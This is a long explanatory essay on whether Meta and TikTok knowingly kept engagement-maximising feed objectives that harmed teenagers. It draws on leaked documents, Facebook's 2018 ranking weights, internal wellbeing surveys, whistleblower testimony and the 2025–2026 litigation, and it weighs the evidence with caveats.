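# Whether documented corporate knowledge of harm turns a misspecified objective into a chosen one

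## What separates a misspecified objective from a chosen one?

Social media companies use ranking systems to score posts and videos and put the highest scorers at the top of each user's feed. They tune these systems to raise engagement, which is measured use of the platform, such as time spent, return visits, likes and comments. Since 2021, whistleblowers, journalists and litigants have published many internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and from rivals including TikTok, in which employees discuss harm to teenage users. A common explanation of such harm is specification failure, meaning that the company gave its system the wrong target and the system hit it. The documents make that explanation harder to accept, because a company that learns its target is harmful and keeps it no longer seems to be making a mistake.

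Instagram is the best-known case. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes an internal slide presentation from March 2020. According to the slides, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta continued to set targets for use. Court filings, which the newspaper cites second-hand, describe a goal of 40 minutes a day per user in 2023 and a plan to reach 46 minutes by 2026. In September 2024, Meta also launched Teen Accounts, which put users under 18 into private accounts with restricted messaging and limited notifications.

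Two accounts of this sequence compete. Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, told a Senate subcommittee that the harm came from "deliberate choices" by leaders who knew how to make the products safer. According to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP in March 2026, the companies have long replied that any harm to children is an unintentional byproduct of wider social problems or of bad actors who get round safeguards. They have also disputed that social media use causes psychological harm. The byproduct defence is compatible with the company having known everything. If the causal denial is right, there was no harm to accept, though a company can still knowingly run a risk that never materialises.

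### Objectives, proxies and principals

An objective is the quantity that people set a system, or the team running it, to maximise. Most objectives are proxies, which are measurable quantities, such as time spent, that stand in for what someone really wants. The principal is the person or body whose wishes the objective should express. For a feed, that could be the company, its users or the public. A specification failure, or misspecification, is a harm that arises because the stated objective omits or misstates something its setter wanted.

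The manager of a telephone help line wants callers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to count, so she rewards staff for the number of calls they finish per hour. Staff soon find that the quickest way to finish a hard call is to transfer it to another department. They finish more calls per hour, callers ring back angrier, and nobody on the staff has disobeyed an instruction. The mistake was the manager's, because the measure she chose left out something she herself wanted.

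Now suppose a contractor owns the help line and earns a fee for each finished call. The same number serves the contractor very well, and only the callers have reason to complain. Time spent on a feed is similar. It is a poor proxy for what users value, since people can spend an hour on something they wish they had left after ten minutes, but it seems to be a good proxy for advertising revenue. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing the companies, quotes a former Meta advertising executive as saying, "More usage correlates with more money." Calling a feed misspecified is therefore incomplete without naming the principal, because a feed can fail its teenage users while doing just what the company wants.

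### Three levels of objective

People who argue about the objective of "the algorithm" often mean different things by it. The most basic is the quantity that the ranking model predicts, which is roughly the chance that a given user will like a post, comment on it or watch it to the end. Engineers weight these predictions and add them into a score. The model has no information about a girl's sleep or her view of her body unless someone supplies it, and it makes no sense to blame the model for leaving these out.

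At the level above the model, managers judge product teams by metrics such as daily users or time spent. Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's user-protection work until 2015, stressed these metrics when he testified to another Senate subcommittee. He said that Meta gives employees concrete incentives to move whatever it measures, and that metrics determine how many people work in a department. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023) adds that Meta treats a problem it does not measure as nonexistent. The school districts' lawyers quote similar testimony from Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist, who said that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement.

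The company's commercial goal is a third thing. For Meta, it is revenue, nearly all of it from advertising. Time spent contributes to revenue, but a change to the feed can raise one and lower the other. Executives then have to decide which they care about more.

The same harm can be an error at one level and a choice at another, which is why the levels need to be kept separate. For example, Simons, who now sits in the British Parliament, recalled a conversation at Facebook about the advertising system. He testified that the system had identified which users were new mothers and was showing them advertisements for body creams and cosmetic surgery that would make them feel bad about their bodies. Presumably nobody asked for this. The system was predicting clicks, and these advertisements got clicks, which is a textbook case of misspecification. But Simons said a colleague had worked on ways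 to change the system and could not get them released because they would have reduced clicks and therefore revenue. If that is accurate, somebody pursuing the commercial goal weighed a known harm against money and kept the system as it was. The testimony is one former employee's memory of a conversation, in an extract that the plaintiffs picked, and it concerns adults and advertisements, so it proves little about Instagram's teenagers.

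### Three points in time

The dispute is also about timing. Someone sets the objective, and later someone at the company learns that pursuing it harms people. The company then either keeps the objective or changes it.

The term "specification failure" describes the original choice of a target fairly well, provided that the people who chose it did not foresee the harm. Once the harm is discovered, the term fits only if something else explains why the knowledge did not lead to a correction. The alternative is to call the objective chosen, meaning that its setter keeps it while understanding its effects and being able to change it. Either condition can fail. A researcher's slide may not reach or convince the person who sets targets, or the people who understand the harm may have no workable alternative.

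Béjar's evidence bears on both conditions. He returned in 2019 for two years as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, and on 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and other senior leaders with survey figures on bullying, unwanted sexual advances and other bad experiences among users aged 13 to 15. The email gives an unusually exact date by which the company's leaders had been told about those harms. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied with sympathy, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, asked for a meeting; Béjar says Zuckerberg never answered. On the ability to change, Béjar points out that his team had built tools for bullied and harassed teenagers before 2015, and that he found them gone when he came back. But most of his evidence concerns unwanted contact and the handling of complaints, and it does not directly show that anyone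 told Zuckerberg the time-spent target was causing the damage.

In practice the three points are hard to separate, because companies keep revising their objectives. In the school districts' brief, the lawyers quote a line from Mosseri's testimony about Zuckerberg suggesting "that teen time spent be our top goal in 2017", while the reported target of 40 minutes a day dates from 2023. Each new target is a new decision, made with what the company knew by then. A target set in 2023, after the internal research and Béjar's email, is therefore stronger evidence of choice than one set in 2017, even if its wording is less striking.

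Change is a matter of degree too. A company can keep time spent as the goal but add a guardrail metric, a second measure that a product change must not worsen beyond a set limit. It can also restrict messages and notifications for teenagers while leaving the ranking target alone. Whether such steps correct the objective or only soften some of its results depends on how much they limit what teams may do to raise the main metric.

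### Three descriptions of what happened next

Suppose the help-line manager reads the complaints and keeps her target. There are at least three ways to describe her.

- She has left an error uncorrected. She still wants callers to get help, but she doubts the complaints, or they got lost on the way to her, or she cannot think of a better number.
- She has accepted a harm as a cost. She believes the complaints, knows of another measure, and decides that cheap calls are worth some angry callers. If the anger went away by itself she would be pleased.
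- She is seeking the harm. Frustrated callers give up and stop claiming refunds, and that is what she is after. If the anger went away her plan would fail.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how sharply the second and third descriptions differ, especially when the harm is nearly certain. Still, the difference in what each manager would welcome is enough to sort most claims about the companies.

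The third description is strongest for compulsive use. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the suit 29 states filed in 2023 accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children. Compulsive use directly raises time spent, so if the compulsion is itself the harm, the harm is very close to the target, and "side effect" starts to look like the wrong phrase. Misery over body image is different. Hardly anyone argues that executives wanted teenagers to be depressed, and such misery raises time spent only if miserable girls scroll more, which would need separate evidence. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict anyone. When a lawyer in Los Angeles asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use a product more if it is addictive, he said he did not think the question applied, according to WTOP's copy of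 the story. The right description probably varies from harm to harm, even on one platform.

The two main whistleblowers do not quite agree on the description either. Haugen alleges that Facebook accepted harm to users when it repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and their safety and "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". Béjar says that leaders aware of the harm chose not to investigate or address it, which is close to wilful blindness, or deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one already suspects. Yet he also describes managers who have no means of understanding what their systems do not measure, and he doubts that his proposed reforms would much affect profits. If he is right about the reforms, the profit motive explains less of the inaction than Haugen thinks, and inattention or a preference for not looking must explain more.

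### Why the label matters

The obvious reason to distinguish a misspecified objective from a chosen one is blame. Most people judge someone who makes a mistake less harshly than someone who knowingly lets others be harmed, and the law grades fault in a similar way. In the same week of March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent without knowing of any harm.

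The remedy also depends on whether the company has failed to correct an error or has accepted the harm. Better measurement should help a good deal with an error. Béjar proposes that companies survey teenagers about their experiences and publish the results, for instance by reporting on each earnings call the percentage who received unwanted sexual advances that quarter. But if a company has already decided to tolerate the harm, it will mostly learn from a better survey more exactly how much it is tolerating. Someone then has to make tolerating the harm more expensive for the company or prohibit the practice that causes it.

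Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 tries both. Ortutay puts it at $17 billion, against company revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026) gives up to $18 billion over the next decade, which, spread evenly, comes to less than 1% of that revenue a year. For a company that weighs costs coolly, the product terms may matter more than the money: a hard cap in the daily time limits for children, and no push notifications during weekday school hours. Those terms limit how far Meta can pursue time spent among children, whatever its executives believe about harm. Béjar's own experience points the same way. He told the Associated Press that what changed behaviour inside the company was an attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission stepping in and requiring something. (His reporting proposal would presumably work partly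 by this route, since a bad figure on an earnings call is also a cost.)

### Where the evidence comes from

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on civic misinformation and then counter-espionage, so she had read the research on teenagers but not conducted it. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) records that she gave internal documents to the Wall Street Journal and complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. CNN's *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’* puts the release at tens of thousands of pages. The Journal published its articles in September 2021. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general then investigated, and their work led to the 2023 suit. Béjar testified in November 2023, after a subpoena in a government investigation had led him to reread his old emails and he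 had concluded that nothing had changed.

The states' case went to trial in the federal court in Oakland before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She also presides over the multidistrict litigation (MDL) in the Northern District of California, which groups related federal youth-harm lawsuits before one judge. More than 3,300 further suits by young people and their families are in California's state courts. These lawsuits oblige companies to give internal documents to their opponents, and much of what outsiders know about the companies' deliberations came from those opponents. In October 2025, for example, a state judge let plaintiffs' lawyers display several internal documents in open court for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025).

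The quotations come from a brief that the school districts' lawyers filed in November 2025 to persuade the judge that a jury should hear the case, which affects how much they can prove. At that stage the lawyers had only to show a genuine dispute of fact, and the judge had to read the evidence in their favour. They naturally chose the most damaging lines. One much-repeated message appears in the brief as "IG is a drug… We're basically pushers", with a gap in the middle and no surrounding context. It shows that somebody at Meta wrote those words, but not whether the writer was joking or whether anyone who set targets agreed. The companies are selective too, since they hold the rest of the record and decide what to publish from it. In The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), a Meta spokesperson responds to the suits by saying that the company stands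 by its record and has been building safety tools for more than a decade.

Cross-examination would help answer this question, but there has been less of it than one might expect from the number of lawsuits. The settlement with the states ended the Oakland trial shortly after Mosseri began to testify and before Zuckerberg took the stand. The second Los Angeles trial stopped during jury selection when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled too, as Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports. TikTok had settled before the first Los Angeles trial began, and most of the internal documents the jury saw there were Meta's.

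## What were the feeds built to maximise, and who set the targets?

A ranking model learns its predictions from data, but people set the weights that turn those predictions into a score, such as how many points a like or a comment is worth. Whether a company chose its objective therefore depends a good deal on who set the weights and how often they changed them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives a practical reason why companies count users' actions. A company may want advertising revenue, or users who are happy enough to return next year, but it has no good way to measure how showing one video to one user affected either goal. It can see whether the user watched the video. Because every post brings this kind of feedback, engagement became the usual proxy for those goals.

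### How a feed scores a post

When a user opens the app, the system gathers the posts it could show her. For each post, it predicts the probability of each action she might take, multiplies that probability by the points assigned to the action, and adds up the results. The post with the highest total goes to the top. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the same steps in the formula Twitter released. Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula.

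TikTok's version came out in December 2021, after Ben Smith of the New York Times obtained an internal document written for employees. Gizmodo reproduces the formula, which in slightly tidied notation is:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The newspaper did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick* takes P to be a predicted probability, E an estimate of how long the user will watch, and V the value that TikTok places on each outcome. This seems the natural reading. If it is right, staff could make the feed favour long viewing over likes by raising V(playtime). The document calls the equation highly simplified and, according to We Got This Covered, adds that the real one is much more complicated but follows the same logic. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document, called the method "traditional stuff" in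 an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021), and he credited TikTok's edge to its enormous data and highly engaged users.

TikTok's actual values are not in the formula. For Facebook they are public, at least for 2018. In January of that year the company reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, a points total for what people did with one another's posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, part of the Wall Street Journal's Facebook Files series, published the points: 1 for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on Haugen's disclosures, adds that Facebook could multiply the total by a figure for how close the people were, such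 as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (The two articles disagree about RSVPs to events, which Metz puts at 15 points and the Journal at 30.)

Suppose a friend's holiday photo and a post attacking a local politician compete for the top of one user's feed. The example below uses invented probabilities and the 2018 points, and leaves out the closeness multiplier.

| Action | Points | Photo: probability | Photo: score | Attack: probability | Attack: score |
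|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Heart reaction | 5 | 5% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 0 | 12% | 0.60 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 0.30 | 1% | 0.30 |
| Total | | | 0.85 | | 0.95 |

The attack ranks first. Now suppose staff cut the value of an angry reaction to 1.5 points and change nothing else. The attack earns 0.18 for anger instead of 0.60, its total drops to 0.53, and the photo ranks first. The user's tastes and the model's predictions have not changed.

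### How Facebook picked the points

Employees had little more than a month to do it. According to Metz, an internal note from December 2017 describes a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also ran experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would later write. The points therefore reflected both what users said they valued and what would get them to post again. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the research looked quite limited because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

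The company's motives were similarly mixed. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) told users that the feed would favour posts that spark conversations. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and said he expected time on Facebook to fall. According to internal memos, comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Hagey and Horwitz report that an employee in a training video gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty to its users and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

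Those reasons do not obviously conflict, and MSI seems to have begun as a fairly sincere attempt at a better proxy that also suited the business. James Barnes, a former employee, told the Journal that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire.

### Testing and launch

Before releasing a change, a company usually runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a random sample of users and comparing them with users who still have the old one. Staff check whether the change improved its target metric and stayed within the limits on the guardrail metrics. Then someone decides whether to launch. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had run three such tests of MSI, at different strengths, and that this was standard practice.

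The results were good for the business. The Journal reports that in tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz, however, describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists both revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed as having risen. The two accounts may cover different periods or use different measures of time spent. On either account, the change hurt Facebook's business less than Zuckerberg's public warning had suggested.

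Companies can also use guardrails to protect engagement from safety features. *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*, the school districts' brief, cites an internal TikTok report on a screen-time tool for minors. The report listed "stay duration", the time users spend in the app, as a guardrail metric and recorded no statistically significant change in it. In another test, stay duration fell by an amount redacted in the public copy of the brief. The report on that test described the fall as within guidance, so someone had apparently decided how much lost time was acceptable. The plaintiffs' lawyers conclude that TikTok accepted safety features only if they left revenue untouched. These two reports don't fully support that conclusion, since a company would want to know how any change affects its main metrics, and TikTok seems to have accepted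 some loss in the second test.

"Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," a TikTok project manager wrote about a time-limit tool, according to MPR News (2024), which drew on documents from a lawsuit against the company. In tests, the tool reduced use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Another limit of A/B tests is that they usually measure one change at a time, so a company can approve every change to a feed without assessing their combined effect. Meta made more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021, according to an internal presentation that the plaintiffs cite in discussing Reels, Instagram's short-video feature. Seventeen of them led to "integrity regressions", Meta's term for setbacks in keeping harmful material and behaviour in check. A witness said that Meta did not test how the launches interacted and later saw that together they had made things worse.

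### How often the formula changed

Facebook began revising its use of MSI within months. In April 2018, staff found that the metric was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries where the feed showed a different mix, with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team decided that optimising for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions, or visits to the app. Falling or stagnant use prompted each of these reviews, which is some evidence that MSI was ultimately meant to increase use.

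Facebook took longer to change the metric in response to complaints about what it rewarded. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told the company that their feeds had got worse. That November, an internal memo reported that posts with more negative comments drew more clicks, and warned that the incentives did not appear to match the company's mission. In April 2019, two researchers relayed an estimate from a Polish political party's social media team that the ranking change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

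The first targeted correction in the published record came in spring 2020, when Facebook reduced the "downstream MSI" boost for civic and health content. The boost promoted posts that the system predicted would draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that reducing it for those two categories reduced the spread of false material.

Facebook took longer still to reduce the weight of the angry reaction. In December 2019 it was worth as much as any other emoji. Facebook then cut it to 1.5 points, and in September 2020 an internal post announced that it would be worth nothing from around 1 October, more than two and a half years after MSI launched. The same revision was to ignore deleted comments and single-character comments. Facebook chose at least one number in the formula partly for public relations reasons. Metz quotes a July 2020 planning document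 in which staff had consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

A platform can replace its main objective as well as adjust it. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and creators responded with sexualised and misleading thumbnails. YouTube then switched to expected watch time, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recounts. The switch fixed a fault in the old proxy, but the new one also rewards keeping people on the site.

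Lars Backstrom, then a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to track the problems down. The record partly supports him, since staff did find problems and change weights. This shows that the objective could be adjusted, but the record covers Facebook's News Feed, and mainly political content, so it offers little evidence about whether anyone adjusted Instagram's objective for the sake of teenagers.

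### Goals for teenagers

The public evidence on teenagers is mostly about company targets, and much of it comes from quotations that the school districts' lawyers selected. Meta's interest in teenagers was partly financial. One document in the brief estimates the lifetime value of a user who joins Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for any older teenager, because users who join at 13 stay so long. It recommends that the company "acquire teens as young as possible". A 2018 presentation put the cost of losing teenagers at about $12 billion in present value. By 2024, another document called new teenage users "mission critical" to Instagram.

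Meta estimated that its work in high schools would raise daily teenage use by 5% over 18 months. The brief says that Zuckerberg himself directed a "lockdown sprint" to launch Facebook Live in early 2016, partly to win back teenagers. It also says that Meta rushed out Reels after TikTok's American launch in 2018 cut into teenage growth.

Recruiting teenagers is a different goal from keeping them scrolling. A company could want every 14-year-old in the country to open an account and be content with ten minutes a day from each. Most of the later Meta quotations are about recruitment. The line about making teen time spent the top goal for 2017 is much closer to what the plaintiffs need, but it shows Zuckerberg suggesting the goal, and the lawyers cite no document adopting it. The reported milestones of 40 and 46 minutes a day were for Instagram users generally. The business model connects the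 two goals, since a teenager who joins but hardly looks at the app brings in little advertising money.

TikTok's documents have a similar gap. According to the brief, the company treated stay duration as a "top-level metric" and planned to raise average daily use between 2021 and 2022, but the figures for both years are redacted in the public copy, and the target does not seem to have been specific to teenagers. Other plans were. In a rebranding plan, the company aimed to make people aged 13 to 18 heavy users, and its objectives for 2019 included attracting teenage boys, which it tried to do by advertising on Snapchat.

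The campaign worked. According to MPR News, a presentation to TikTok's leaders estimated that 95% of smartphone users under 17 used the app at least once a month, and an employee said it had "hit a ceiling among young users". TikTok later tried to attract older people but committed internally to not overlooking those aged 13 to 17.

### The companies' account

The 2021 TikTok document gives a broader set of aims. Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists four goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. But We Got This Covered takes its metrics from the same document, and they are retention, meaning whether people come back, and time spent. Neither would distinguish a user who benefits greatly from the app from one who cannot stop using it. Because TikTok had settled, its executives did not have to explain these choices to the first Los Angeles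 jury.

Zuckerberg set the targets. He testified in Los Angeles on 18 February 2026, in what the Associated Press (2026) described as a landmark trial. Good Morning America (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2016 email from him about increasing time spent by 12% over three years. Zuckerberg accepted that the company had once had such goals and said, "we changed that." The lawyer also produced 2022 documents, attributed to Mosseri, that reportedly described Instagram's "primary goal" as keeping people engaged, especially teenagers.

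Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* reports that Zuckerberg denied that the milestones of 40 and 46 minutes reflected an effort to maximise scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. The lawyer contrasted this with his earlier statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time. Lee (2026), in *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’*, reports that Zuckerberg also rejected claims that Facebook and Instagram are addictive when he was deposed for the New Mexico trial.

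His account could be right. Executives might use a milestone as a forecast to check the health of the product, with nobody's pay depending on it, which would make it different from a target. Simons's testimony that teams received bonuses for raising engagement is evidence against this reading. But Simons worked in Facebook's AI research group from 2018 to 2022, so he may not have known how Instagram set its goals. Meta could largely settle the matter by publishing the criteria it used for Instagram bonuses and launch reviews in those years.

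Meta's published accounts of ranking are less specific. In a version from March 2026, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* says that prediction models help select the content a user is most likely to engage with, and lists "some of the significant predictions" and the signals behind them. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* includes a prediction of how long the user will spend looking at a post. It also says that pressing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the score of that post and others like it. Users can switch to a chronological feed of accounts they follow. These pages describe what the system predicts but leave out the points, which are also needed to work out what Meta is trying to maximise. The points for 2018 became public only because Haugen took the documents. For TikTok, the 2021 document remains the most detailed account cited here, but it also omits the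 values.

### Who could change the objective

The public record does not establish who set the targets at TikTok. The school districts' lawyers say one person stated that more active users and more clicks bring traffic, which the company turns into revenue. They call this the company's governing principle, but the speaker's name is redacted in the public copy of their brief.

More is known about who set the targets at Facebook. Data scientists proposed the points and ranking staff revised them, apparently every half-year, since one note lists weights for the first half of 2018 and another lists proposed changes for the second half of 2020. A spokeswoman told CNN the company updated the formula continually. Zuckerberg made some of the larger decisions himself. He changed the product managers' goal in January 2018, and in April 2020 he considered a proposal to extend the cut in downstream MSI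 beyond civic and health content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team that proposed it, told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea but the company would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with MSI.

Simons described the same pattern, testifying that when a proposal that would reduce engagement reached Zuckerberg and his executives, they favoured the existing system. Stepanov's memo is probably better evidence, because she wrote it at the time and for colleagues who had to act on it. Together, the two accounts suggest that Facebook's staff could revisit the objective several times a year, but that a revision that substantially reduced engagement needed Zuckerberg's consent.

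## What did the companies' own research find about teenagers?

Meta and TikTok both collected some evidence of what their objectives were doing to users. Employees needed such evidence to argue for a different objective. Meta's studies are much better documented because Haugen released whole slide presentations and the school districts' lawyers later obtained more. Outsiders know TikTok's research mostly from sentences that lawyers quoted in complaints and briefs.

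In most of the studies, researchers asked people how they felt and whether the app had anything to do with it. In others, they looked for correlations, such as one between how bad a teenager feels about her body and what her feed contains. Such a correlation can arise because the feed makes her unhappy, because unhappy girls seek out that content, or because something else, such as bullying at school, leads to both. An experiment can separate these explanations because researchers randomly choose who gets a changed version of the app, but few internal experiments on well-being have become public.

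### Body image and "one in three"

The most quoted line from this research is probably "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," the headline of a 2019 slide. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made the slide public in the Wall Street Journal. The 32% figure from March 2020 looks like the same result in different words.

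The survey covered 22,410 users, according to *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*. The company, then still called Facebook, published the slides with its own comments in September 2021 as *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, which explains the procedure. Respondents in six countries, aged from 13 to over 65, each answered six yes-or-no questions drawn at random from a list of "hard life moments" such as loneliness, anxiety or family stress. The questions concerned the past 30 days and life in general, and did not mention Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once then got follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. Very few respondents answered the follow-up on body image, including fewer than 150 teenage girls.

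Raychoudhury (2021), the company's head of research, broke down the results in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, a reply to the Journal. Of the girls who said they were struggling with body image, 22% said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5% said it had no impact, which leaves 32.5% who felt worse. These percentages cover only girls who had already reported a problem, which the slide's headline omitted. Raychoudhury faulted the Journal for not making this explicit either, though the article did describe the slide as summarising research on girls "who experience the issues".

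The one-third figure comes from a sample of fewer than 150 girls, so it represents fewer than 50. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could easily lie between about 25% and 40%, and this sample was not random. The question is also hard to answer, because a girl can accurately report that she felt worse after scrolling but cannot observe how she would have felt that month without Instagram.

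Meta's main objection is that most of the answers were neutral or good. On 11 of the 12 issues on the slide, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. Among girls who had felt lonely, 51% said better and 13% said worse, and for sadness the figures were 57% and 9%. Boys were more likely to say "better" on all 12. This is a fair reply to a headline that called Instagram toxic for teenage girls without qualification. Further down in their article, Wells and colleagues reported that the company's researchers thought the effects of negative comparison were manageable for most teenagers.

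But the reassuring figures come from the same survey, so they have the same defects. Raychoudhury points out that 38% of teenage girls who struggled with suicidal thoughts and self-harm said Instagram made these issues better. According to Facebook's annotations, fewer than 200 respondents answered the follow-up on suicide and self-injury, and that number appears to include adults. In the annotations, Facebook cautions readers against over-interpreting the positive results too. This is sound advice, but the company didn't really follow it in its public reply.

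Whether Meta knowingly kept a harmful objective depends on what it knew about the teenagers Instagram harmed, not on Instagram's average effect. Suppose Instagram cheers up most lonely girls and makes a third of the girls with body-image trouble feel worse. A company might reasonably weigh the benefit to the lonely girls, but the other girls would still feel worse.

The March 2020 presentation reported that 66% of teenage girls on Instagram experienced negative social comparison, which means judging oneself against others and coming off worse. It described the problem as more serious on Instagram than on its rivals, because TikTok is built around performance and Snapchat around jokey filters that keep attention on the face, while Instagram shows bodies and lifestyles. It also warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the posts, could lead users deep into harmful material. The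 research behind the Instagram presentations included surveys, focus groups and diary studies. Focus groups and diary studies are good for learning how girls describe a downward spiral, but they give little idea of how many girls experience one.

### Teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts

In October 2019 Instagram researchers presented another study, which combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with a survey in the United States and Britain. Raychoudhury says the survey covered 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers, while the school districts' lawyers give a total of 2,503. In the result that drew most attention, reported by Wells and colleagues, 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts said the thoughts had started on Instagram.

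The researchers had asked respondents which of 12 feelings, such as loneliness or not being attractive, they had experienced in the past month. They then asked those who ticked any whether any of the feelings had started on Instagram. Facebook says in its annotations to this presentation that the chart left out everyone who had such feelings but traced none of them to Instagram, and that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. If that is right, the true shares among teenagers with suicidal thoughts were nearer 3% in the United States and 6% or 7% in Britain.

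The company prefers a different figure, that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed, or 16 people, said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. (Sixteen out of 2,605 is closer to 0.6%.) The share of the whole sample is useful for estimating how many users are affected, while a doctor who wants to know how often suicidal teenagers link their thoughts to Instagram needs the share of suicidal teenagers. With 16 people, neither estimate can be precise, and respondents may misremember where their suicidal thoughts began.

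The lawyers quote other figures that seem to come from the same chart, again without the correction. One is that 41% of teenagers who felt unattractive said the feeling started on Instagram. The lawyers also repeat the presentation's claim that one in five teenagers say Instagram makes them feel worse about themselves. According to the annotations, that was true only of the British respondents.

On a slide based on the focus groups, researchers wrote that teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. The company had recruited these 40 teenagers because they reported bad experiences. The moderators' guide also included a direct question about how social media could play a negative role for someone with mental health struggles. The teenagers may have raised the subject before the moderators reached that question, but the slide doesn't include enough evidence to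 show that they did. Raychoudhury adds that the same teenagers described Instagram's overall effect on them as positive.

Some of the researchers resented the annotations. The school districts' brief quotes the researcher who wrote the teen survey, who testified that the sample was representative "to the best of our ability" and that the company's comments made it "sound like I was just guessing". The company's position on the sample is stronger, since the survey could reach only accounts with an up-to-date email address. Another employee wrote that they understood why the company had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit. That employee accepted that the surveys did not prove causation but still thought they were reason enough to act.

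### Larger surveys of comparison and bad experiences

Small samples were less of a problem in Meta's later work. In one survey of over 50,000 Instagram users, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with other people's on the app, and 34% felt a lot of or extreme pressure to look perfect, compared with 23% of users overall. In another survey of 100,000 people, about one in ten said they often or always experienced negative social comparison on Instagram. Wells and colleagues report that in large surveys in 2021, researchers matched people's answers to company records of how long they had used Instagram and what they had seen there. These two surveys were probably among them.

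The samples are large enough that the percentages are unlikely to be flukes, and comparison is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy focus groups. But even a larger sample wouldn't show whether Instagram is the cause. Teenage girls compared their appearance with one another's before Instagram existed, and a survey of Instagram users has no group of similar girls who don't use it.

In May and again in October 2019, Meta researchers also asked 30,000 Instagram users about 18 kinds of bad experience, and teenagers reported significantly more negative experiences than adults in 11 of them. The figures that Béjar emailed to Zuckerberg in October 2021 came from a similar survey, which covered the previous seven days. People remember last week better than last year, and a girl who says that a stranger made a sexual advance to her on Instagram is reporting an event, so she does not have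 to work out what caused her mood. This makes Béjar's kind of survey the most convincing use of self-report in the record, at least for unwanted contact and bullying. It is weaker evidence on whether engagement-based ranking produced the contact.

### Loss of control

Compulsive use is the harm most closely tied to the engagement target, and Meta studied it repeatedly under the name "problematic use". When one employee asked whether to call it addiction, the recorded answer was "we would never want to say that!"

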